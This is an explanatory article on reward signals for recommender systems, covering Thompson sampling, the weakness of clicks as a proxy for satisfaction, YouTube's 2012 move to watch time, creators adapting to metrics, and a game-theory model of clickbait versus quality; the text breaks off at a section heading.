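# Choosing a reward signal for recommenders: clicks, watch time and blended engagement metrics

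## What is a reward signal, and how does a recommender learn from it?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks items from a large collection to show each user, such as videos for a home page, songs for a playlist or articles for a news site. Most commercial recommenders learn from their users by logging what people do with those items and, over time, showing more of whatever drew the desired response. The reward signal is the recorded outcome that engineers build a recommender to increase, and someone has to choose it before learning begins. It can be a click, a purchase, minutes watched or a rating.

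The choice of reward signal has a large effect on what users see, because the learning method favours recommendations that produce whatever outcome the engineers picked. Clicks are the simplest choice and an old one. Many platforms have since moved to watch time or blends of several signals, but the learning method changes little, so this section explains it using clicks as the reward.

### Impressions and click-through rate

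An impression is one showing of one item to one user. Platforms set the exact rules for what counts. YouTube, for example, counts an impression when at least half of a thumbnail, the still image that represents a video, is on screen for more than one second. Thumbnails in emails, in notifications and on other websites do not count. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions.

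Suppose a video has two candidate thumbnails, A and B, and the platform shows each one 1,000 times to similar visitors on its home page. A gets 100 clicks and B gets 60, so their click-through rates are 10% and 6%. These rates are ordinary. Half of all channels and videos on YouTube have a rate between 2% and 10%, according to its *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*.

The visitors need to be similar because click-through rate depends on the audience as well as the image. YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics* gives the example of a video with a rate of 9% over its first 10,000 impressions, mostly among loyal fans, and 3.5% a week later, after 100,000 impressions. The later viewers knew the channel less well. If the platform had shown A in the first week and B in the second, it would have learned very little about the images from the difference in their rates.

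### The signal and the satisfaction it stands for

Platforms cannot directly measure whether a person was glad to have watched something. They therefore use a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that takes the place of one they cannot measure, such as the clicks a server logs.

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) frames this using measurement theory, which social scientists use for things they can't measure directly, such as "quality of life". The paper treats the value of a recommendation to a user as a hidden yes-or-no variable V, and treats clicks, replies, shares and likes as stronger or weaker evidence about V. The recommender should then try to increase the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did. A reply is some evidence that the user valued the recommendation, but people also reply because they are angry.

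In practice, recommenders usually don't model the hidden variable. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), which draws on the experience of people who work on large recommenders, says the usual approach is to rank items by the probability of a desired reaction, which "may or may not" serve what is valuable to the people involved. Training on clicks and views assumes that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value, an assumption that *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls imperfect.

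Sometimes the logged signal is a proxy for something that is itself a proxy. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking system at Netflix built on a large language model. The system's stated objective is long-term "member utility", which the paper describes as a proxy for satisfaction and retention (whether people keep coming back to the service). Logs don't contain member utility, so the positive examples in the training data are events such as long plays and strong explicit feedback, with thresholds that differ between types of content.

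### Arms, exploring and exploiting

Even after engineers choose clicks as the reward signal, the recommender can learn which thumbnails get more clicks only by showing them to people.

Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem. "One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several levers, or arms, with unknown payouts, and learns about each arm only by pulling it. In a recommender, the arms are the options, such as videos or thumbnails. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that runs a separate bandit for each of billions of short videos, using a handful of frames from the video as the arms.

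Exploiting means showing the arm with the best record so far. Exploring means showing another arm to learn about it. A purely greedy system, which always exploits, can get stuck. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three arms. The first has 600 successes in 1,000 tries, the second has 400 in 1,000, and the third has 2 in 5. A greedy system will show the first arm more or less forever. It is right to ignore the second, which is almost certainly worse. But it also ignores the third. Five tries are too few to estimate that arm's true success rate reliably, and it could well be above 60%.

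One common remedy is to show a random arm a small fraction of the time. This keeps information coming in, but in this example half of the random tries on the two lesser arms go to the second one, where there is nothing useful left to learn. With hundreds of arms, the waste is much worse.

Exploration can also reduce engagement on a live platform. When Han and colleagues served the candidate frames at random, their "satisfied" click-through rate fell by 0.86% compared with a fixed thumbnail. This composite metric also reflects longer watching and actions such as likes. Choosing among the candidates with a bandit raised it by 1.72%.

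Exploration may still be worthwhile in the longer run, because new items have no record and a system that relies only on past records will keep favouring old ones. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this at Pinterest by limiting one group of users to content that existed before the experiment began. A comparison group could also see new content, after the team removed an equal amount at random to keep the two pools the same size. Exploring new content reduced engagement in the short term, but later gains in retention outweighed the loss.

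### The Beta-Bernoulli update

To explore sensibly, a system needs to represent how uncertain each arm's rate is. Bayesian statistics does this with a probability distribution, called the prior before the data come in and the posterior afterwards.

Say a thumbnail has a true click-through rate θ (theta) that nobody knows. Each impression then works like the toss of a biased coin, with a click at probability θ and no click at probability 1 − θ. This is a Bernoulli trial. The usual prior for θ is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its height at θ is proportional to

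θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), and its curve gets narrower as a + b grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely under it.

Now n impressions produce s successes. If θ were known, the probability of that result would be

C(n, s) θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ

where C(n, s) is the number of orders in which s successes can fall among n trials. By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to this probability times the prior. C(n, s) does not involve θ, so it only affects the overall scale and can go. What remains is

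θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ × θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ = θᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹

The right-hand side has the shape of a Beta distribution again, with new parameters. A Beta(a, b) prior with s successes in n impressions therefore gives the posterior

Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

The update adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b. The prior's own a and b act like successes and failures from before the experiment, so statisticians call them pseudo-counts.

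This takes very little computation and memory, because the system needs only two running totals per arm and the order of the clicks makes no difference. Han and colleagues do not store the posteriors. Their servers rebuild them from the totals whenever a user opens the page. This simplicity depends on treating θ as fixed and each impression as independent of the others, and an audience that changes over time breaks the first assumption.

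For the two thumbnails, start from Beta(1, 1):

| Thumbnail | Impressions | Clicks | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | Beta(101, 901) | 10.1% |
| B | 1,000 | 60 | Beta(61, 941) | 6.1% |

The two posteriors have standard deviations of about 0.95 and 0.75 percentage points. Their means differ by 4.0 points, and the standard deviation of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the means are more than three standard deviations apart. The probability that A has the higher rate is about 99.9%. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (Jeunen, 2025) gives an exact formula, a finite sum, for the probability that one Beta-distributed quantity exceeds another.

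With much less data, the conclusion would be far less certain. If each thumbnail had only 10 impressions, with one click for A and none for B, the probability that A is better would be about 76%.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling turns these posteriors into decisions. At each impression the system goes through the same steps:

1. For every arm, draw one random value from its posterior. The draw for A might be 0.097 and the draw for B 0.066.
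2. Show the arm with the highest draw.
3. Record whether the impression was a success.
4. Add 1 to that arm's a after a success, or 1 to its b after a failure. Leave the other arms alone.
5. Repeat at the next impression.

Each draw is a plausible value for the arm's success rate. Russo and colleagues warn against mistaking it for a simulated click.

Each arm is therefore shown with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. In the three-arm example, Russo and colleagues put these probabilities at about 0.82 for the first arm, 0.18 for the third and practically zero for the second. Exploration is concentrated on arms that might still turn out to be the best. For thumbnails A and B, the search is nearly over, because B would win only roughly one draw in two thousand. Exploration tapers off without a schedule, since the draws vary less as the posteriors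 narrow.

William R. Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for choosing treatments in medical trials. It stayed obscure for the rest of the century, according to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025). Much of its revival goes back to *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011). Working at Yahoo, Chapelle and Li compared it with the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which was more popular at the time. UCB scores each arm at the optimistic end of its plausible range and always shows the arm with the highest score.

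They measured regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. In a simulation with ten changing items and a million steps, Thompson sampling had a regret of 9,105, against 24,145 for UCB. When feedback arrived only once every 1,000 steps, Thompson sampling's regret rose to 59,256 and UCB's to 226,220. Delay increases UCB's regret more because UCB is deterministic. Until new data come in, it keeps showing the same arm, even a bad one, while Thompson sampling keeps varying its choices. Real platforms nearly always have some delay, which Han and colleagues give as a reason for choosing Thompson sampling over UCB.

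Chapelle and Li also replayed about 34 million randomised showings of news articles from the Yahoo front page, collected over seven days in June 2009. The reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Thompson sampling got significantly more clicks than the alternatives when feedback was delayed by one hour. Because clicks were also the evaluation metric, the experiment measured how well the method finds clicks, but not whether readers liked the articles.

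The 2011 paper lacked theory, but that followed quickly. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved that regret grows only with the logarithm of time. The next year, *Thompson Sampling* (2012) settled a question open since 1933 by proving that the method is asymptotically optimal for yes-or-no rewards. This means that in the long run, no algorithm that works across all such problems can have regret that grows more slowly.

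### What the prior does to a new arm

Long-run guarantees are of little use in a new thumbnail's first few hours, when the prior largely determines how often it is shown. Suppose thumbnail C joins A and B with the flat prior Beta(1, 1). Its mean is 50%, on a site where 10% is already a good rate. A random draw from this prior beats A's draw about nine times in ten, so C gets about 90% of the impressions until its own results start to affect its draws.

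*Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that large platforms often don't learn from results immediately. The learning system takes in data in batches, commonly two to eight hours apart, and a weak thumbnail can hold most of the traffic until the next batch. If the results counted at once, C's posterior would soon fall and the loss would be small.

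Their remedy, developed at the games platform Roblox, sets the new arm's prior so that its draw beats the current leader's with a chosen probability, such as 3%. In a simulation, they added an arm with a true success rate of 1% to five arms with rates between 5% and 9%. The best version of their prior earned 9.5% more reward than a flat prior. In a live test on Roblox thumbnails, the new system raised the rate of qualifying plays by up to 0.20%. The live test doesn't isolate the prior's effect, though, because the older system also discarded the existing thumbnails' history whenever a new one arrived.

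Han and colleagues use past data instead. A vision model scores each frame for quality, and frames with similar scores share a prior whose mean is their historical success rate. If frames like C had averaged 6%, and the engineers gave that history the weight of 50 impressions, C would start at Beta(3, 47). Its draw would then beat A's about one time in eight, so C would still be shown, but much less often.

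### Nothing in the update checks the definition of success

The method above uses counts of successes and failures, and someone outside the algorithm has to define success. Russo and colleagues write the reward as r(y), where y is the observed outcome and r is a "known function" that represents preferences and that the algorithm takes as given. Han and colleagues define success as a qualified visit or sustained playback, and their derivation matches the one above line for line. Rewards that are not yes-or-no require a distribution other than the Beta, but someone still has to choose r.

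*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that shows how much the choice of reward can matter. The researchers put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall and used Thompson sampling to choose how it spoke. Each of the six arms combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. They ran the same algorithm with three definitions of success, for about 480 conversations each: a user rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with a goodbye or thanks, and a conversation of at least two turns.

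Fast, detailed speech had the highest success rate of all six arms when success meant two turns, at 59.8% of 117 conversations. It had no successes when the definition was a proper goodbye, but that result comes from only eight conversations because the algorithm soon stopped choosing that arm. The three runs also had different visitors. Even so, the sampler was working correctly in both runs when it favoured fast, detailed speech under one definition and dropped it under another.

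Likewise, Beta(101, 901) is the right posterior for thumbnail A if success means a click. If all 100 viewers who clicked had closed the video within five seconds, the posterior would be the same, and A would still get nearly all of the impressions. The update requires a definition of success but doesn't test whether that definition is a good one.

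## Why is a click a weak measure of satisfaction?

People decide whether to click on a video before they have seen any of it, based on the thumbnail, the title and perhaps the channel name. A click therefore records that the video looked appealing, and viewers find out only afterwards whether they like it.

Clicks are also a weak measure of satisfaction in web search. *The Anatomy of Relevance* (2015) separates how relevant a page is from how relevant it looks in the snippet, the few lines of text shown for each search result. Searchers can judge only the snippet before they click, so their clicks depend on how relevant the page looks.

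Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming*, measured how much people can tell about an article when they click on it. They had 32 people browse lists of real news items on a mobile device. After each click, but before seeing the article, participants rated how much they expected to like it from 1 to 5. After reading, they rated how much they had liked it and how good the content was.

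When they clicked, readers had only a faint idea of an article's quality. Their quality ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with what they had expected before reading and 0.82 with what they felt afterwards, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of the increase probably comes from readers rating quality and reporting how they felt at the same time. But three experts had also sorted the articles into high and low quality beforehand, and with their labels the correlation still rose from 0.15 before reading to 0.33 after.

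### Accidents, position and popularity counts

Some clicks are mistakes and don't reflect interest in the item clicked. People hit the wrong spot on a small screen, or mistake an advertisement for an article. *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues, 2018) studied this on Yahoo's mobile apps using dwell time, the time between a click and the user's return. On one advertiser's page, the dwell times formed three clusters. The shortest, at around 1.8 seconds, came from people who bounced straight back. The other two came from people who looked briefly and left, and people who stayed.

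Nobody can check which clicks were accidental, so any cutoff is a guess. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) uses a fixed cutoff, such as 3 seconds. Tolomei and colleagues instead estimated a cutoff from the data, then removed the clicks below it from the training data of a model that predicts ad clicks. Ads served with the retrained model had a 3.9% higher click-through rate and brought in 0.2% more revenue. Accidental clicks do less harm when a platform compares two thumbnails in the same place on the page, because both thumbnails should get about the same number.

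An item's position in a list can make clicks an even weaker measure of satisfaction. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) asked 204 people in the United States to choose one news article from each of several randomly ordered lists of ten. If position made no difference, each place would get about 10% of the 816 clicks. The top article got 17.8% and the bottom one 7.8%.

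The researchers also assigned each article a number of likes and shares at random. Articles with the highest like count in their list got 21% of the clicks, and those with the lowest got 7.2%. Participants had to pick exactly one article per list, whereas in a real feed they could have scrolled past them all, so the effects may differ in size there.

Both effects are proportionally larger than the difference between thumbnails A and B, which had click-through rates of 10% and 6%. If a platform always showed B at the top of the page and A at the bottom, B could easily get more clicks. Platforms can correct for position by shuffling the order of items for a small share of visitors. Displayed like counts are harder to correct for, because an item that got a lucky start really does have more likes.

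### Satisfaction without a click

The opposite error also happens. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the answer on the results page and leave, and search researchers call this good abandonment. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), human labellers judged whether 6,904 search queries had been successful:

| | Successful | Unsuccessful | Share successful |
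|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with a click | 4,684 | 325 | 93.5% |
| Queries without a click | 1,008 | 887 | 53.2% |

More than half of the queries without a click were successful. A system that counted only clicks as successes would have missed 1,008 of the 5,692 successful queries, about 18%. The sample includes many difficult sessions by design, so these shares do not describe search traffic as a whole.

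Social feeds often show the whole post, so readers have even less reason to click. *LiRank* (2024) describes how LinkedIn added a "long dwell" signal to detect members who read a post with interest but do nothing else. LinkedIn's feed still used the signal in 2026, alongside likes, comments and shares, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026).

### Splitting a satisfied view into two factors

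With a video thumbnail, satisfaction without a click hardly arises, because people have to click to watch the video. The share of impressions that end in a satisfied view is then a product of two probabilities:

satisfied views per impression = P(click) × P(satisfied | click)

Click-through rate measures only P(click), but satisfaction also depends on P(satisfied | click), the probability that a person is satisfied given that they clicked. If people can be satisfied only by clicking, then P(satisfied) = P(click) × P(satisfied | click). On a results page or in a feed, people can also be satisfied without clicking, which adds the term (1 − P(click)) × P(satisfied | no click).

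Now suppose that the platform could find out how everyone who clicked felt afterwards, and that 25% of A's clickers and 60% of B's were satisfied. Both thumbnails lead to the same video, so the difference comes from who clicks and what they expect to see.

| Thumbnail | Impressions | Clicks | Clickers satisfied | Satisfied views | Satisfied views per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 25% | 25 | 2.5% |
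| B | 1,000 | 60 | 60% | 36 | 3.6% |

A wins on clicks and B wins on satisfied views. A also leaves 75 people disappointed, against 24 for B.

Ranking by clicks can give the right order. A gets 1.67 times as many clicks as B, so ranking A first would be correct if more than 36% of its clickers were satisfied. If the share of satisfied clickers were the same for every item, ranking by clicks and ranking by satisfied views would give the same order. Clicks become a poor guide when that share varies a lot, especially when it is lowest for the items with the most clicks. Clickbait, a title or image that promises more than the item delivers, raises clicks while lowering the share of clickers who are satisfied.

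More data will not fix the problem, because it reduces random error but not bias, an error that comes from measuring the wrong thing. With 100,000 impressions instead of 1,000, the posterior for A's click-through rate would be about ten times narrower, and the platform would know almost exactly how often people click on A. It still couldn't tell from those clicks that three quarters of the people who clicked were disappointed.

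In this example, Thompson sampling produces fewer satisfied views as it learns from clicks. Showing A and B equally often, without learning, would produce 30.5 satisfied views per 1,000 impressions. After ten impressions of each and a single click, on A, the system shows A about 76% of the time, and satisfied views fall to about 27.6 per 1,000. After 1,000 impressions of each, it shows A almost every time, and satisfied views fall to 25 per 1,000.

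### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

Cristos Goodrow, who took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, recalled this problem in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). His team used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views soared, but the team then noticed that people were hopping from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a thumbnail of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about it, and try another video, then another. The system counted every one of these clicks as a success.

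Until March 2012, YouTube chose the videos beside the player and on the home page by the number of clicks they received, according to its post *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012). YouTube compared this to recommending a TV show because many people had briefly landed on it while channel surfing. It added that thumbnails sometimes "don't paint the whole picture" and that titles can be unclear. It announced that month that time watched would become the leading signal, although clicks would still count.

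In August, YouTube explained that the old system had been "designed to drive views" and had rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. The new one favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on the site, including time spent watching other videos afterwards. In October, YouTube extended the focus on watch time to its search results.

Goodrow wrote for YouTube in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. He had earlier told Business Insider that just as many people kept visiting the site and that watch time rose significantly. The Business Insider article says average watch time reached four minutes by May 2012, up from one minute a year earlier, but doesn't define the average. The August post reports "less clicking, more watching" and an immediate rise in viewing time across the site, but gives no figures.

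These statements are good evidence of what YouTube rewarded and when, because the company told creators publicly at the time and its three posts over seven months are consistent. The fall in views is also believable, since YouTube had little reason to invent an embarrassing result.

The fall in views and rise in watch time on YouTube are weak evidence that viewers were happier. Views can fall while satisfaction rises. In the running example, moving every impression from A to B would cut clicks by 40% and raise satisfied views by 44%. But views would also fall if the recommendations had become less appealing. The rise in watch time mainly confirms that the new system did what its engineers built it to do. YouTube inferred from longer viewing that people were "happier with the content they've found", but it published no comparison with a control group that would let outsiders check.

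The company also had a financial reason to prefer watch time. The August post mentions more revenue for its partners, and Business Insider points out that people who watch longer see more ads. A spokeswoman later told Fortune (2019) that the change was meant to reduce deceptive clickbait, which could also be true.

In an interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow compared the old system to a camera shop that recommends whatever most people buy. He said it would be better if customers later told the shop how much they liked the camera. Watch time is closer to knowing how long they kept the camera than how much they liked it. YouTube later added surveys because people sometimes regret what they have watched.

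### Comparing clicks with what follows them

Researchers outside YouTube have compared clicks with what people do next, mostly on news sites. In a study by Lu and colleagues, participants clicked on 36.3% of the low-quality articles they saw and 31.4% of the high-quality ones. The researchers had balanced the two groups by position and topic, so neither explains the difference. The low-quality articles had more persuasive titles (an average of 2.16 on a four-point scale, against 1.61 for the high-quality ones), but people spent less time on them and left earlier.

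The gap was much wider in a week of logs from Sogou, the Chinese news feed that the articles came from, with average click-through rates of 15.4% for low-quality articles and 8.4% for high-quality ones. But positions were not balanced in the logs, and a feed that rewards clicks may have given the low-quality articles better ones.

In *The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption*, Iizuka, Seki and Kato (2021) studied more than 10 million sessions on Gunosy, a Japanese news app. They found that readers clicked more on low-quality articles but scrolled less far through them. They used a list of vulgar and violent words to identify low-quality articles and a panel of three experts to identify high-quality ones, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

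The team then ran an A/B test, which splits users at random between two versions of a service. For one month, half of these users saw high-quality articles in the top three places. Their click-through rate on articles fell by 3.2% on iPhones and 4.1% on Android phones, while ad sales per user rose by 3.6% and 5.6%. If the team had judged the test by article clicks, it would have rejected a change that made the company more money. Ad sales don't measure satisfaction either, but at least an article's title could not directly increase them.

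Clicks can also differ from what readers do after opening an article. In *Multi-Faceted Ranking of News Articles using Post-Read Actions*, Agarwal, Chen and Wang (2012) compared the click-through rates of about 8,000 articles on a large American news site with how often readers shared, emailed, printed, commented on or rated them. They measured click-through rates on visits in which the site had shown a random list of links, so that position would not distort the results. The correlations were very low, even within a single news category. Part of the reason is that sharing is public, and people were happy to read about crime but less inclined to send it to their friends. A low correlation with sharing therefore doesn't prove that clicks are a bad guide to what people enjoyed in private.

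*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a more positive result from a test at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. The analysis covered about 56,000 subscribers over roughly a month. For half of them, a prediction of personal interest made up 20% of each article's ranking score.

| | Without personalisation | With personalisation |
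|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Cancelled clicks | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Share of article read | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Time on article | 103.4 seconds | 105.1 seconds |

A click counts as cancelled here if the reader stayed for five seconds or less, or scrolled through less than a tenth of the article. Click-through rate rose by 14.6%, but behavior after the click barely changed. Most of the rise came from people scrolling past fewer articles, since clicks per person went up by only 1.2%.

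The decomposition may explain why rewarding clicks did no harm at Aftenposten. Its editors choose which articles the algorithm may rank, and the articles all come from one newspaper. P(satisfied | click) probably doesn't vary much among them, so most extra clicks lead to satisfied readers. On an open platform, where anyone can upload a video and choose its title, P(satisfied | click) may vary more, and extra clicks may not bring more satisfaction.

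Most of these comparisons use reading time or scrolling to measure satisfaction, but those measures are also imperfect. For *Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application* (2019), a researcher reviewed 321 news pages that people had left quickly and judged that about two thirds could have satisfied them anyway. Some pages contained little more than an election result, and many had titles that suggested photos. This was one person's judgement, but it is plausible that a short visit sometimes satisfies the reader.

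### The case for clicks

Clicks do contain information about satisfaction. In the sample of search queries above, 93.5% of those with a click were successful, against 53.2% of those without one. Goodrow, writing for YouTube, calls a click "a strong indication" that the viewer will be satisfied, since people don't click on things they don't want to watch. P(click) is also one of the two terms in the decomposition, because a video can't satisfy people who never click on it. A better reward signal therefore has to include clicks and add something to them.

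Popular videos also tend to hold people's attention. Park, Naaman and Berger (2016), in *A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube*, looked at 1,125 random videos and, separately, at 1,814 viewings by 158 volunteers. In both sets, people watched a larger share of a video if it had more views, after allowing for its length and age. When the view count was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale), people watched another 2.6 percentage points of the video in the random set and 4.5 in the volunteers' viewings. By then, YouTube had spent several years promoting videos that people kept watching, which may have produced some of this relationship.

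The strongest practical argument for using clicks is that they are plentiful and fast. Every impression leads to a click or no click, usually within seconds, while a viewer may take half an hour to finish a video. Agarwal and colleagues found that actions such as sharing were much rarer than clicks and harder to predict. Survey answers are rarer still. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows questionnaires on about 0.5% of video views and gets responses to fewer than 2% of them, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views.

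Satisfied views are rarer than clicks, so differences in them also take longer to detect. After 1,000 impressions each, A leads in clicks by more than three standard deviations, while B leads in satisfied views by only about 1.4. The platform would need more than five times as many impressions to be as sure of B's lead as it is of A's, even if it could tell who was satisfied. If it had to rely on questionnaires at Kuaishou's rate, getting 100 answers about thumbnail B would take at least a million clicks, or nearly 17 million impressions.

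## How do creators respond to the signal that is rewarded?

The examples so far treated thumbnails A and B as given, so the recommender only had to find the better one. On most platforms, the people who upload videos also choose the thumbnails, and they earn more when the recommender shows their videos more often. Once they work out what the recommender rewards, they can produce more of it.

YouTube's "Reply Girls" made videos to attract clicks when clicks still counted most in recommendations. In 2012, YouTube gave heavy weight to video responses when it suggested what to watch after a popular video. Some women uploaded short responses that sometimes said little about the original, usually with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. They also copied the original's tags, according to WNYC Studios. YouTube paid popular uploaders, so a click could earn them money even if the viewer left after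 four seconds.

Many users complained about the Reply Girls, but the complaints are doubtful evidence about the videos themselves. The Daily Dot asked at the time whether the complainers, mostly men, would have minded the same videos from men. How soon viewers left is better evidence, and it began to affect recommendations when YouTube switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube told WNYC Studios that the switch was not just a reaction to the Reply Girls and that work on it had begun the year before.

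### Video length becomes the target

Creators adapted to watch time within months. By August 2012, some had told YouTube that they were making their videos shorter so that people would watch a larger share of each one, and others that they were making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire. The length of the viewer's whole session counted, so a short video did not benefit from having a high percentage of it watched, and a long one could lose viewers if it dragged.

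Many creators settled on longer videos anyway. In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, the comedian Cody Ko describes going from six or seven minutes to between 12 and 16. Ko believed the algorithm preferred longer videos, but they could also carry several ads. Not all of the extra length was padding, since Ko found that longer videos held viewers better and credited the room for more jokes.

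In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, Kerkhof (2021) studied the advertising motive using about a million videos by German YouTubers. YouTube allowed only one ad break in a video unless it ran for ten minutes or more. Few creators knew this until November 2015, when a new YouTube tool made it obvious. Creators whose videos had already been close to ten minutes could reach that length most easily, and Kerkhof used this to separate the effect of extra ads from the effect of being keen on money. Videos with more ad breaks got more views but fewer likes per view. Their creators also became 20 percentage points less likely to copy mainstream content, probably because viewers who dislike ads can easily find another mainstream video.

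TikTok created a similar threshold in 2023, when it replaced a fund for popular videos with one that paid only for videos longer than 60 seconds. For *The death of TikTok’s $2 billion Creator Fund is stoking fears*, Sternlicht (2023) spoke to Alexa Santos, who thought her recipe videos worked best at 15 to 20 seconds but was stretching them past a minute to qualify. A few months later, TikTok (2024) announced that its users spent half their time on videos longer than a minute, and presented this as a sign of growing interest in longer stories. Some of that viewing may have reflected growing interest, but TikTok had also been paying creators to make longer videos.

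These cases show that creators respond to rewards, but they can't show what would have happened under a different reward signal. Researchers have used game theory to study that question.

### A game between quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a recommendation. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into it. Quality, such as fact-checking, benefits users, while tricks, such as a sensational headline, make the item worse for them. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort.

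The game goes through these steps:

1. All creators choose their quality and tricks, and pay the cost whether or not anyone sees the result.
2. A user arrives. The platform sets aside any item that would give this user negative utility, meaning that the user would be better off doing something else.
3. The platform recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement.
4. The user consumes it, and its creator collects a fixed reward for the recommendation.

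Suppose that a unit of quality costs a creator 1 and a unit of tricks costs 0.2. Engagement is quality plus tricks, and the user's utility is quality minus tricks. A creator who wants an engagement of 2 could supply two units of quality, at a cost of 2, or one unit of each, at a cost of 1.2. The user's utility is 2 from the first item and 0 from the second, which is just enough for the user to stay. The creator can't replace any more quality with tricks, because the user's utility would become negative and the platform would not show the item.

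Every creator faces the same calculation, so every item contains equal amounts of quality and tricks. The amounts depend on the competition. Suppose two creators compete for a recommendation worth 3. If one always aimed for the same engagement, the other could win every time by aiming slightly higher. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, both therefore choose at random from a range. An item that costs 1.2 wins 1.2/3 = 40% of the time, so its average reward is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, equal to its cost. Every other item in the range also breaks even on average. Quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 3/(1 + c), where c is the cost of a unit of tricks. The better of two random draws from this range averages two thirds of the maximum, so the recommended item has an average quality of 2/(1 + c).

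| Platform ranks by | Cost of a unit of tricks | Average quality | Average tricks | Average engagement | Average user utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 0 |
| Quality | any | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

### Quality rises with tricks, and falls when they cost more

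Immorlica and colleagues prove that whenever users are all alike and tricks such as sensational headlines take effort, items with more tricks are also higher in quality. A creator who adds tricks has to add quality as well, or users will leave.

Immorlica and colleagues also prove that average quality falls as tricks take more effort (see the table). Each unit of quality comes with a unit of tricks, so when tricks take more effort, creators produce less of both with the same total effort. The researchers conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort learning to game them.

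The example gives two reasons to be cautious about that advice. First, users gain nothing from the higher quality, because the extra tricks cancel it out and utility stays at zero. Second, the theorem covers only tricks that are easier to produce than quality. If a unit of tricks cost more than 1, creators would get engagement most easily through quality alone, so they would drop the tricks and average quality would return to 2. A platform that makes tricks only slightly harder may therefore lower quality, but making them much harder would raise it.

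### When ranking by engagement backfires

Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending items at random. Suppose that an item made with no effort gives users a utility of 1. Under random recommendation, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances of being recommended, so creators make none and users get 1. Under engagement ranking, creators add tricks until users get almost no utility, an average of about 0.0015 with the costs above.

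Ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This requires users who differ widely in how much they tolerate tricks, and it does not happen in the table, where engagement ranking always gets more engagement. Under engagement ranking, a creator then has to aim at one type of user and can expect to win only a small part of the audience, so they have less reason to invest. Quality appeals to everyone, so when the platform ranks by quality, creators compete for the whole audience and invest more. In one case with ten types of user and a recommendation worth 1, the average quality that users consume is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking.

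These results don't all apply to the same platform. The proof about random recommendation assumes identical users, while the proof about lost engagement assumes very different ones. Immorlica and colleagues found that with just two types of user, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random recommendation. They use ranking by quality as a benchmark, which is an ideal because platforms can't observe quality directly, but they suggest that a rough version based on occasional user feedback might still be worthwhile.

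### Checking the game against Twitter

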